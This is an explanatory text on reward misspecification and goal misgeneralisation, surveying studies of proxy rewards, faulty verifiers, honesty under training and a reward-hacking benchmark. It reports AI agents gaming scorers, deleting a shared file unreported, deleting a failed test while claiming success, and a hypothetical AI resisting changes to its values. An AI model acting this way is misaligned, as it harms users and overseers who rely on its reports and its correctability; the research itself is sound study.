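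Partial credit also changes which policy is best. A model that always passes 84% of the tests has an expected reward of 0.84. One that solves the problem half the time and otherwise fails every test has an expected reward of 0.5, although only this second model ever produces a working program. The theorem on potentials doesn't rule this out, because the run ends when the model submits its answer and the partial credit remains in the return. Setting the final potential to zero would cancel the partial credit, so all failed answers would earn the same, as they do under the all-or-nothing reward.

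The labels for helpful and unhelpful answers depend on a single language model's judgement, and the test with one small update covers only one early point in training. Li and colleagues also limit their conclusion to algorithms that score whole answers without a critic, a separate network that estimates how well an unfinished answer is going.

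## What happens as optimisation gets stronger

A flawed proxy reward often works well at first, as in the battery example, where the true value rose before it fell. The theorem on hackable rewards shows that a harmful change in behaviour exists, but not whether training will produce it. That depends on where the agent starts and how hard it optimises.

### Why the true return rises and then falls

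Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the rise and fall with the geometry of visit counts. The warehouse graph, with near trips N on one axis and far trips F on the other, gives a small version of their argument. Suppose every parcel is perishable on one hot day, and the designer values a parcel at 4 in the cold far bay and 1 in the near bay. The true return is then N + 4F, but the robot still trains on a bonus of b = 1, so its proxy return is N + 2F.

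Each reward function's return rises fastest in one direction on the graph. For the proxy, this direction adds two far trips for every near trip, and for the true reward it adds four. The angle between the two directions is about 12.5 degrees, so most changes either raise both returns or lower both.

Early in training, the robot wastes much of its shift, so its policy lies inside the triangle of possible shifts. It might make 28 near trips and 14 far trips, using 280 of its 840 steps. Small improvements move the policy roughly in the proxy's direction until the shift is full and the policy reaches the triangle's long edge. From there, the proxy return can rise only if the robot moves along the edge by giving up one far trip for every three extra near trips. Each such trade adds 1 to the proxy return and subtracts 1 from the true return.

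| Stage | Near trips | Far trips | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 28 | 14 | 56 | 84 |
| The shift becomes full | 48 | 54 | 156 | 264 |
| End of training | 210 | 0 | 210 | 210 |

The best possible true return is 280, from 70 far trips.

As training optimises the proxy reward, the true return can rise and then fall in any environment with finitely many states and actions. Karwowski and colleagues show that if the angle between the proxy and true rewards is below 90 degrees and training starts inside the region of possible visit counts, the true return rises until training reaches the region's boundary. Training then has to turn and follow the boundary, and it may turn again at later edges. The true return can start to fall at any of these turns. The proxy gain for each unit of change in visit counts also shrinks after each turn, which makes a decline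 more likely later in training.

A smaller angle makes a decline less likely, but the angle alone doesn't determine whether one happens. On the hot day, a bonus of 10 puts the proxy about 9 degrees from the true reward, and the robot goes to the best corner. A bonus of 1.9 puts the proxy only 5 degrees away, but the robot goes to the wrong corner.

To see how common declines are, Karwowski and colleagues generated grids with and without a cliff, tree-shaped environments and environments with random transitions. In each, they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure, from near-random behaviour to the best policy for that proxy. The true return rose and later fell in 19.3% of the experiments, which produced 30,400 data points. This figure includes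 declines of any size, and random blends may not resemble the mistakes that designers make, so it does not estimate how often real rewards fail.

### Stopping before the decline

A designer who knows the largest possible angle θ between the proxy and the true reward can work out when to stop training. Let φ be the angle between the proxy and the direction in which training is now moving. The angle between that direction and the true reward is then at most φ + θ. If φ + θ is less than 90 degrees, the true return is still rising. Otherwise it may be falling.

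The designer can't see φ directly but can measure how much proxy return each unit of movement brings, which is |R| cos φ, where |R| is the length of the proxy's arrow. The rule is therefore to stop when

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < |R| sin θ

In the warehouse, |R| is √5, or about 2.24. The robot gains 2.24 per unit of distance until its shift is full, then 0.32 along the edge. With θ set at 12.5 degrees, the right-hand side is about 0.48. This is more than 0.32, so the designer stops at the edge with a true return of 264. A designer who believed the angle was at most 5 degrees would compare 0.32 with about 0.19, keep optimising, and end up with a true return of 210.

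Stopping early can sacrifice reward, because the rule halts training as soon as any possible true reward would start to fall, even if most of the others would keep rising. If the warehouse proxy had been exactly right, following the rule would have given a return of 156 instead of 210, a loss of 26%. In the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented every decline but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. They recommend it where avoiding a decline is essential.

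The rule also requires an upper limit on the angle and an estimate of the visit counts, which is hard to obtain in a large environment. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the agent's behaviour. If the estimate of the angle is too low, the agent may end up as badly off as it would have without the rule.

### Stronger agents on the same flawed reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the first systematic test of whether stronger agents do worse at the intended task when trained on flawed rewards. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured the wrong quantity, and one measured the right quantity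 in only part of the road network.

They trained agents on each proxy and scored them with the true reward. They mainly varied the size of the neural network, changing the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation.

| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
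| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalises health costs too little | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political costs | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
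| Insulin | Measures health risk instead of the cost of treatment | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies led to a lower true reward, and in four of those cases the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size. Pan and colleagues call these changes phase transitions.

In one case, a car under the agent's control had to merge onto a highway from a ramp. The designer wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded average speed. Small networks merged the car, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger networks stopped it on the ramp permanently. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 19 cars travel at 30 metres per second when nobody merges and at 25 when one car does. If the car merges, all 20 cars average 25. If it stays on the ramp, the average is 19 × 30 / 20 = 28.5, so the proxy reward is higher even though one car never finishes its commute.

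A network with a single hidden layer of four units did acceptably on this task. Pan and colleagues could clearly label 23 networks as acceptable or problematic, and 7 of those were problematic. A designer who extrapolated from the smaller networks would not have predicted the problematic behaviour.

The insulin agent got worse more gradually. Larger networks were better at lowering the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but they used more insulin. Pan and colleagues assumed that an emergency visit costs $1,350 and a unit of insulin $0.32, so avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. At those prices, the larger networks' treatment cost more overall, which matters to a patient who can't easily afford it.

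Strengthening the agent in ways other than enlarging its network could also lower the true reward. In the traffic simulation, an agent with finer control over acceleration earned about the same proxy reward but a lower true reward. In the COVID simulation, more testing gave the agent better information and slightly lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that underweights smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The count of five doesn't include this decline.

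Some stronger agents did better on the true reward, because a flawed proxy can still reward skills that the task needs. When the Riverraid proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, larger networks flew more skilfully, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints.

Pan and colleagues also checked whether their proxies were simply bad measures of the true reward. Only the highway proxy correlated negatively with it. The others correlated positively, and agents still hacked several of them. The correlation was usually weaker for trained agents than for agents early in training, so a designer who validates a reward on early behaviour will tend to overrate it.

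### When a verifier accepts wrong answers

Pass/fail verdicts used to train language models look like a much closer proxy for the intended task. The verifier is usually right, and the gap consists of the cases where it accepts a wrong answer (a false positive) or rejects a right one (a false negative).

Random verifier errors do little harm to training. If a verifier flips 40% of its verdicts at random, a correct answer earns the reward 60% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time. Correct answers still earn more on average, so training moves the agent in the right direction, but more slowly. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study which found that training with about this much random flipping caused little loss.

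Egashira and colleagues tested what happens when a verifier's mistakes follow a pattern that a model can learn. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training with a perfect verifier raised accuracy from about 20% to about 90%. They then added one kind of mistake to the verifier at a time.

| Mistake the verifier makes | Effect on the share of correct answers |
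|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower improvement, similar final result |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common mathematical format | Slower improvement, similar final result |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Even slower improvement |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close enough to the right one | Stops improving at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving at a lower level |
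| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

False negatives mostly caused delays, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered them. When the verifier rejected English, Qwen switched to Chinese. OLMo learned to fool the language detector by repeating certain English words.

False positives did lasting damage. A verifier that accepted near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. The algorithm learns only from differences in reward between answers to the same question, so it stops improving once they all earn the reward.

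The two trigger words had different effects because the models learned a different way of answering with each one. With "Certainly", they opened with the word and then did the sum properly. With "python", they wrote something like a program and made up its output instead of using the arithmetic they already knew.

Egashira and colleagues then tested many three-token phrases as triggers. The result depended largely on how often the model already used the phrase and whether its answers containing the phrase were better or worse than its other answers, both of which can be measured before training. Common phrases led to collapse if they went with worse answers and to a plateau if they went with better ones. Rare phrases that went with worse answers tended to disappear before they did harm.

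The verifier's overall error rate was a poor predictor of how well the models trained on it would do. In one test, the researchers halved the range of near misses the verifier accepted by limiting it to one side of the correct answer. This verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models trained on it did worse, especially OLMo, probably because it pushed them to consistently overestimate or consistently underestimate.

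Using a perfect verifier in one training step out of ten mostly eliminated the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required using it in every second step.

### Why the training record can't reveal the problem

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a general condition for reward to rise while correctness falls. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual name for this kind of training.) Let A be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and w the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Assuming the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the share of correct answers is A(1 − w). It falls when

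A × (rate of increase of w) > (1 − w) × (rate of increase of A)

For example, suppose the verifier accepts 50% of answers at first and a tenth of those are wrong, so 45% of all answers are correct. If it later accepts 80% and half of those are wrong, only 40% of all answers are correct, although the reward has risen by 60%.

Wrong answers that the reward function accepts can also reinforce themselves. Training favours accepted answers in proportion to how often the model produces them, so the more of them are wrong, the more strongly training pushes the model towards wrong answers. This effect weakens or reverses if learning to answer correctly also makes the model less likely to produce the accepted errors.

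Moya and colleagues prove that training logs, however detailed, cannot reveal the problem without other information about correctness. The logs contain questions, answers and verdicts, and would look the same if every accepted answer were right. A designer therefore needs checks from outside the verifier, such as people auditing a sample of accepted answers. In the paper's experiments, a correction based on such audits led to fewer accepted errors and more correct answers.

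### A real test suite with real gaps

Egashira and colleagues planted their errors on purpose, while *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) looked at errors already present in MBPP, a widely used set of small Python exercises. MBPP has about three tests per exercise, and some wrong programs pass them all. An extended version has about 105 tests per exercise.

Zhang trained one group of models on the original tests and another on the extra tests, with everything else the same. Each group had five runs of 400 steps on 250 exercises, starting from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Zhang fixed the main comparisons in advance, including the rule that the first group had to fall more than 1.5 percentage points behind for the gap to count as a real loss. Zhang also used the extra tests to score both groups on 292 exercises that neither had trained on.

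The models trained on the original tests finished only 0.20 points behind the other group, and the upper end of the statistical range for the gap was 0.75 points. During training, however, they had earned 8.37 points more reward, so their reward overstated their ability.

About 15% of the rewarded answers failed the extra tests, and this share hardly changed during training. These false positives were concentrated in exercises flagged beforehand by a check that needed little compute. For each exercise, Zhang had collected 16 answers from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. In the 77 flagged exercises, 45.9% of rewarded answers were false positives, compared with 2.1% in the other 173.

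Not all of these answers were wrong, because the extra tests have faults too. Zhang audited all 2,821 and confirmed errors in 47.57%. Most of the others failed for reasons such as invalid test inputs or time limits. In the same experiment with two other small models, 45% and 63% of the false positives had confirmed errors.

The untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs, so training seems to have preserved old mistakes rather than introduced new ones. A wrong program that passes earns the same reward as a right one, so training does not favour either. The number of false positives did not grow in a longer run of 800 steps, which was also planned in advance.

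Zhang states the result's limits. The models were small, the training was short, and even with the better tests the models improved by less than 3 points. On held-out exercises whose original tests were weak, the first group did 1.6 points worse, but most of that gap came from five exercises, and it did not reappear clearly in the other two models.

### Two rewards that start out equal

Some answers can't be verified. For example, a test can show that a program is wrong, but passing tests doesn't prove that it is right. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied what happens when training has to reward such answers anyway.

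In one of their tasks, a model reads a Python function and judges whether it is correct. It can answer "correct", which earns b without any check. Or it can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, which earns r if a program confirms the failure. When the function has a bug, answering "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. An honest attempt earns r with probability p, the model's chance of finding an input that works. Honesty therefore pays better on average when

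pr / b > 1

This resembles the threshold in the warehouse, where the best policy switched bays when b passed 2, except that p can change as the model trains.

Bottman and Oblomkov compared two rewards to separate the effect of the average reward from the effect of checking whether an attempt works. The checker gives r only for an attempt that works. The lottery gives r at random, with a probability equal to the model's success rate before training, whether or not the attempt works. The two rewards have the same expected value at the start of training.

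Most of the experiments used logic puzzles with the same structure as the code task. The model decides whether a statement follows from some facts and rules. Answering "it follows" without a valid proof earns a reward of b, while answering "it doesn't follow" earns r only if the model also gives a complete and valid list of everything that does follow. One starting model, with 3 billion parameters, gave the honest verdict on 99% of the puzzles where the statement didn't follow, and 77% of its lists were valid.

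With pr/b set to 0.95, an attempt at a valid list earned on average 95% as much as a bluff. A valid list earned about 1.23 times as much as a bluff, but some attempts failed. The model trained four times under each reward. Under the checker, honesty dropped to between 6% and 48% and then recovered to between 68% and 85% after 160 steps. Under the lottery, honesty collapsed in all four runs.

The checker made the difference because it rewarded the model for improving. By the end of the checked runs, 86% to 87% of the model's lists were valid, which raised the average reward for an attempt to about 1.07, more than the reward for a bluff. The lottery did not reward improvement, so bluffing still got more reward. A checked run recovers only if the model's attempts improve enough before it stops making them. At pr/b = 0.93, one of two checked runs recovered, and at 0.80 none did.

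Bottman and Oblomkov tested the threshold in seven conditions, including two models for the code task and a maths task in which the model could answer "I don't know". No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed. The maths reward gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. By the same arithmetic, a model that is right 70.1% of the time should start answering "I don't know" when the penalty exceeds about 2.3.

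The model also trains on puzzles and programs for which the unchecked verdict is right. Training on a correct program, for example, teaches it to answer "correct", and some of that lesson carries over to buggy programs. In runs just above the threshold, the model therefore bluffed more at first and became honest again later. On the code task, honesty fell nearly to zero before it began to recover, and it was still rising when training ended.

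Increasing the reward for the honest verdict helps only up to a point, because what the models learn from it also generalises. Before training, the two code models recognised 80% and 74% of correct programs as correct. After 100 steps with pr/b = 2, the figures were 79% and 78%. With pr/b = 3, they were 45% and 52%, because the models had begun to call working programs buggy.

Changing the rewards during training kept models more honest than holding them constant. On harder puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov first rewarded only answers with valid proofs or lists, then switched to a reward ratio at which the original model would have done better by bluffing. The model stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs. Models trained at that ratio from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest, and none was more than 47% honest at the end.

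The collapsed models could still tell the cases apart. Before training, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity to predict whether a statement followed. In the collapsed models, the classifier still ranked a true statement above a false one 92% to 99% of the time, although the models called most of the false ones true.

### How much error is too much

These studies differ on how much verifier error training can tolerate. Work on random errors suggests a limit of 40%, or 15% in another study that Zhang cites. Egashira and colleagues found that a verifier with very few false positives at the start could still cause a complete collapse. About 15% of the answers that Zhang's verifier accepted were wrong, but performance fell by less than a point.

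The results disagree partly because the verifiers had different kinds of flaws. Writing "python" earned the reward on every sum, so a single habit was enough to exploit the verifier. A wrong program that passes three tests works for only one exercise, so Zhang's models had no general trick to learn.

Training strength probably explains some of the remaining difference between these results. The models that learned sums went from 20% to 90% correct with a perfect verifier, while Zhang's models barely improved. Zhang's result is good evidence that ordinary gaps in a test suite do little harm at that scale, but weak evidence about larger models trained for longer. In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, the outcome also depended on the model's skill and the size of the rewards, even when the verifier stayed the same. A designer therefore can't assume that any single error rate is safe in all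 cases.

### How often current models cheat

Public measurements show large differences in reward hacking among deployed models. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026, with a reward hacking benchmark covering 20 models. A model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes scenarios set in 11 environments, with Gray Swan running each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it.

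| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, and the others come from Gray Swan's own page. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places and that Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself.

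Each score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. A score of 4.1% could therefore come mostly from one scenario or from occasional cheating in many.

Even the lowest rate could matter in practice. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that the rate to aim for is "very close to 0%", since agents get chances to cheat many times a day. If an agent had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating at each opportunity, it would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100.

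The results don't fit a simple claim that more capable models hack more, though that claim had good support in 2025. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, described increasingly clear cases on METR's own tests. Models from several developers exploited bugs in the scoring code, even though they showed that they knew users didn't want this. The pattern continued into 2026. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of tasks.

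On Gray Swan's benchmark, by contrast, OpenAI's flagship has the lowest rate, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from an older generation and a lighter product line than Gemini 4 Neon, has the highest. The two findings are compatible because Pan and colleagues kept the flawed reward fixed and changed only the strength of the agent. Before releasing stronger models, companies also repair their training tasks, add monitors and train against cheating, so a comparison of released models reflects the combined effect of all these changes.

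The experiment in *training a misaligned reward seeker* supports this reading. Researchers trained a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus on many real training tasks that were vulnerable to hacking, to imitate what might have happened without their usual prevention work. The model learned to hack, and its behaviour in other settings changed as well. According to the paper, the industry has no general solution. Low rates of hacking in released models therefore seem to depend on continued effort, and they don't show that stronger optimisation has become safe.

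Tests may also understate the problem if a model recognises them. Transformer, a news site, reported that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, was remarkably aware of being evaluated. Records of real work avoid this difficulty, though they measure slightly different behaviour. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Selena Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then told the user it had converted the tests.

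## What the trained agent comes to pursue

The calculations so far mostly compare policies by their returns, on the assumption that training moves the agent towards the best one. This predicts the agent's behaviour in training situations but not its aims. Training only makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and several aims can lead to the same behaviour until conditions change.

### Three aims that fit one training record

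Suppose the warehouse robot trains during a hot summer, when every parcel is perishable, and the designer has set the bonus at b = 3. The best policy is to make 70 far trips per shift, for a return of 280. The designer also wants this on such days, and the robot learns to do it.

At least three aims would explain the robot's record equally well. It may have learned to store parcels where they will keep, to go to the far bay, or to get the payment registered. The table shows how the robot's later behaviour would differ under each aim.

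| Change after training | Store parcels where they keep | Go to the far bay | Make the payment register |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cooling and the bonus move to the near bay | Uses the near bay | Uses the far bay | Uses the near bay |
| The payment system breaks down | Carries on | Carries on | Has no reason to deliver |
| A fault makes payments register without a delivery | Carries on | Carries on | Uses the fault |

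More training on hot days wouldn't distinguish between these aims. All three produce the same actions and rewards on those days, so the rewards give the learning algorithm no basis for favouring one. This ambiguity leads to goal misgeneralisation, as in the maze with the red doors.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the level.

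During training, the coin was always against the wall at the right-hand end of the level. After 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, the agent reliably reached the coin. The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored it and skilfully travelled to the end of the level. The reward function correctly rewarded what the researchers wanted, but moving right had earned the same reward in every training level.

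The agent's score only partly shows what it pursues. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat experiment with the same number of levels and steps, in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The baseline scores this high because an agent that crosses a level often runs into the coin by accident. The 3.63-point difference could come entirely from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

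When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often, and placing it at random in more levels helped further. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could then find coins anywhere in the level.

The designer of the warehouse robot could do the same by moving the cooling to the near bay for a few training shifts, so that a robot that always went to the far bay would lose reward. But this wouldn't distinguish a robot that aims to store parcels well from one that aims to get reward registered, because a correct reward function rewards good storage wherever the cooling is. Only a situation where the reward is wrong or missing can distinguish them.

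### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

An agent can also do badly in new conditions because it can't cope with them. To separate this from goal misgeneralisation, Langosco and colleagues compared how well two descriptions fit the agent's path. The first treats the system as an agent heading for a particular square of a grid, and the second treats it as a device that reacts by a fixed rule to whatever is in front of it. By their definition, an agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward and the first description fits better.

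They tested the definition on a 20 by 20 grid, with paths built to imitate four kinds of behaviour. The middle columns give the negative logarithm of the path's probability under each description, so a lower number means a better fit.

| Behaviour | As an agent | As a device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal, which is where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
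| Goes to the old location after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders unless it happens to meet a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Finds the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The definition sorts these cases correctly, but it requires listing every goal the agent might have and giving each a probability. Langosco and colleagues say that this quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. They also argue that a competent agent with the wrong goal is more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can use its skills to reach very bad states, while an incompetent agent can only cause accidents.

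### Which stand-in an agent learns

In other experiments, agents learned different substitutes for the intended goal. One agent trained in mazes where the cheese it had to find was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. Placing the cheese at random within a small region around that corner helped, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The 2% result for coins therefore doesn't mean a little variety is always enough.

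Another agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training gave it no way to tell whether the colour or the shape mattered.

In the most striking case, the agent received a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the task was almost entirely to collect keys. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent made a point of collecting all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory in the corner of the screen. The agent came to pursue keys even though the designers rewarded it only for opening chests, whereas in the earlier example of means treated as ends, the designer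 had rewarded the intermediate step by mistake.

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn goals that correlate with the reward in training and are easier to learn than the intended one. A goal may be easier because it depends on simpler features, such as a direction, or because the agent meets it more often, as with the keys. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but left them caring about food and love.

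Different parts of a single agent may learn different stand-ins for the intended goal. The CoinRun agent had an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest at the end wall, and having a coin in view made no noticeable difference to them. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor walked through it in all 114 trials where it got that far, moving past the place where the critic's estimates were highest.

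Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses a general model to predict such outcomes. In this model, the probability of a motivation after training depends on its prior probability, meaning how likely the network was to acquire it in the first place, and on how strongly training selects for the behaviour it leads to. This resembles Bayesian updating, with selection in the role of evidence. "Motivation" here only describes behaviour, so a tendency to close every bracket in a program counts as one. In the hot warehouse, all three aims earn the same reward, so selection doesn't favour any of them and their relative probabilities depend on the prior.

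### Whether agents aim at reward

Researchers have long disagreed about the third aim in the warehouse, getting the reward to register. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that reward probably won't be the main thing that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning care about. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

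In Turner's account, reward strengthens the kinds of thinking that led to it. If a robot was recognising trash and steering towards it when the reward came, it will recognise and approach trash more readily in future. Thoughts about reward get stronger only if the robot already had them and acted on them. He compares this to someone eating pizza with friends. The pleasure reinforces thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby", and it makes the person care about pleasure itself mainly if pursuing pleasure led them to the pizza.

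Suppose a trainer rewards the trash robot by pressing a button, and the robot later works out what the button does. If the robot pressed the button itself, it would be trained to press it more. Turner sees no reason for the robot to want that, because training has never reinforced decisions made for the sake of the button. A robot that cares about putting trash away even has a reason not to press the button, since it would end up putting away less trash.

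Turner argues that selecting for agents with high reward need not produce agents that want reward, just as evolution did not make people care above all about their genetic fitness. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, selecting for reward selects equally strongly for reaching the goal and for any other feature the goal always has.

Some theorems also show that certain learning algorithms end up with the best policy for their reward. Turner points out that these theorems assume the agent explores everything, and that a real agent would quickly destroy itself if it tried every action. A warehouse robot that never comes across a fault in the payment system can't learn from experience to exploit that fault.

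Turner acknowledges several of the essay's limits. It covers methods that adjust the policy directly, such as those used on most language models. He expects capable agents to have weaker, secondary values about reward, and he accepts that some people do care about pleasure for its own sake. If an agent pressed the button by accident early in training, it would learn to press it again, so he would keep the button out of reach until the agent understood the consequences. He also concedes that very broad training might strengthen thinking about reward, because that thinking would help on every task, while each specific skill would help on only a few. He had not analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model, which is how companies now train language models, on a very wide range of tasks.

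CoinRun fits Turner's main claim, as the agent learned a behaviour that had accompanied reward and ran past the coin itself when the coin was moved. The evidence is less decisive than it looks, because an agent that cared only about reward might also have run to the end of the level if it had only ever received reward there. The experiment could distinguish these explanations only if the agent knew where the reward now was.

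### Whether a simple reward can be enough

If agents don't aim at reward, a designer doesn't need a reward function that would be safe to maximise. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner describes how a very simple reward might produce an AI that cares about diamonds. He chose diamonds to avoid the complexity of human values. The AI in his story eventually kills everyone, but this doesn't count as a failure there, because the question is only whether training can instil a chosen value.

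The scenario begins with a large network that has learned about the world from data that includes many diamonds, and how to move by imitating people. The trainers reward it for approaching diamonds. They also penalise it for approaching other objects put in the diamonds' place, so that it doesn't learn to pursue shiny things in general. At this stage the AI is too simple to work out that it is in training and behave as the trainers want for that reason.

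Turner thinks the easiest change for the network to learn is a link between its existing concept of a diamond and approaching it. He calls the result a shard, a part of the agent's decision-making that becomes active in certain situations and pushes the agent towards a certain thing. The trainers never have to define how pure a diamond must be, because the agent steers towards typical examples. A few mistaken rewards do little harm.

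The tasks then get harder, from walking to a diamond to winning at chess and solving mazes, but every task ends near a diamond. Every task therefore strengthens the diamond shard, while the skill for any particular task is reinforced less often. Other shards also form, for power, reward, games and human approval. Once the AI can think about its own training, it sees that changing its values would lead to fewer diamonds, and it takes steps to prevent that change.

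This seems to conflict with the theorem by Marklund and colleagues that a proxy must contain a great deal of information to be safe. In Turner's account, though, most of the information comes from the data the network learned from beforehand, and the reward only has to pick out one concept the network already has. The theorem also assumes that the agent maximises the proxy perfectly, which Turner expects not to happen.

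Critics of the plan doubt that the diamond shard would come to dominate the agent's other goals. They argue that training focused on diamonds would produce a rather stupid robot that steers towards diamonds. Making it smarter requires tasks that need thought, and the rewards for those tasks will also strengthen goals mostly unrelated to diamonds, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Even the goals related to diamonds are likely to include seeking glittering things, seeking stones cut in a certain style, or being near diamonds instead of increasing the number that exist.

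Their deeper objection is that the AI's strongest value during training may not survive once the AI begins to reflect on its values and resolve the conflicts between them. Someone may love mocking a rival group and feel only slightly uneasy about it, yet give it up after reflecting on that unease. The critics see no argument in the plan that an AI would settle on diamonds in particular.

They also say that the original diamond problem was to build an AI that definitely optimises for one simple thing, as a way of learning how to aim a mind at a target at all. Turner noted in December 2022 that his story doesn't attempt this, which he thinks would be extremely hard. He lists as open questions whether the diamond concept and the diamond shard would form, and whether the shard would survive a sudden change in how the AI understands itself.

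The game experiments bear on the early part of this disagreement. In CoinRun, a correct reward for coins produced an agent that headed to the right instead, so the critics' worry about nearby stand-ins is justified. Adding a few levels that separated the coin from the wall mostly fixed the problem, which supports Turner's remedy. These agents never reflected on their values, so the experiments don't test the deeper objection.

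### How a trait can rise without being rewarded

Since 2025, researchers have tried to turn these arguments into mathematics that they can test. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, for a population in which each member keeps its own traits, the equation is

change in a trait's share = (covariance of reward and trait) / (average reward)

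The covariance measures how far the trait and the reward tend to occur together. Suppose a language model writes 100 answers, of which 50 earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. In 10 of the answers, the model first considers how its work will be marked, and 8 of those 10 earn the reward. The covariance is 0.08 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.03, and dividing it by the average reward of 0.5 gives 0.06. If the next batch reproduced these answers in proportion to their reward, the share with the trait would rise by that amount, from 10% to 16% (8 of the 50 rewarded answers). Real training makes smaller changes in the same direction.

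The paper demonstrates this with a small simulated policy trained using GRPO, the method used in the coding experiments described earlier. The reward depended only on the quality of each action, and the researchers controlled the correlation between quality and an irrelevant trait. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

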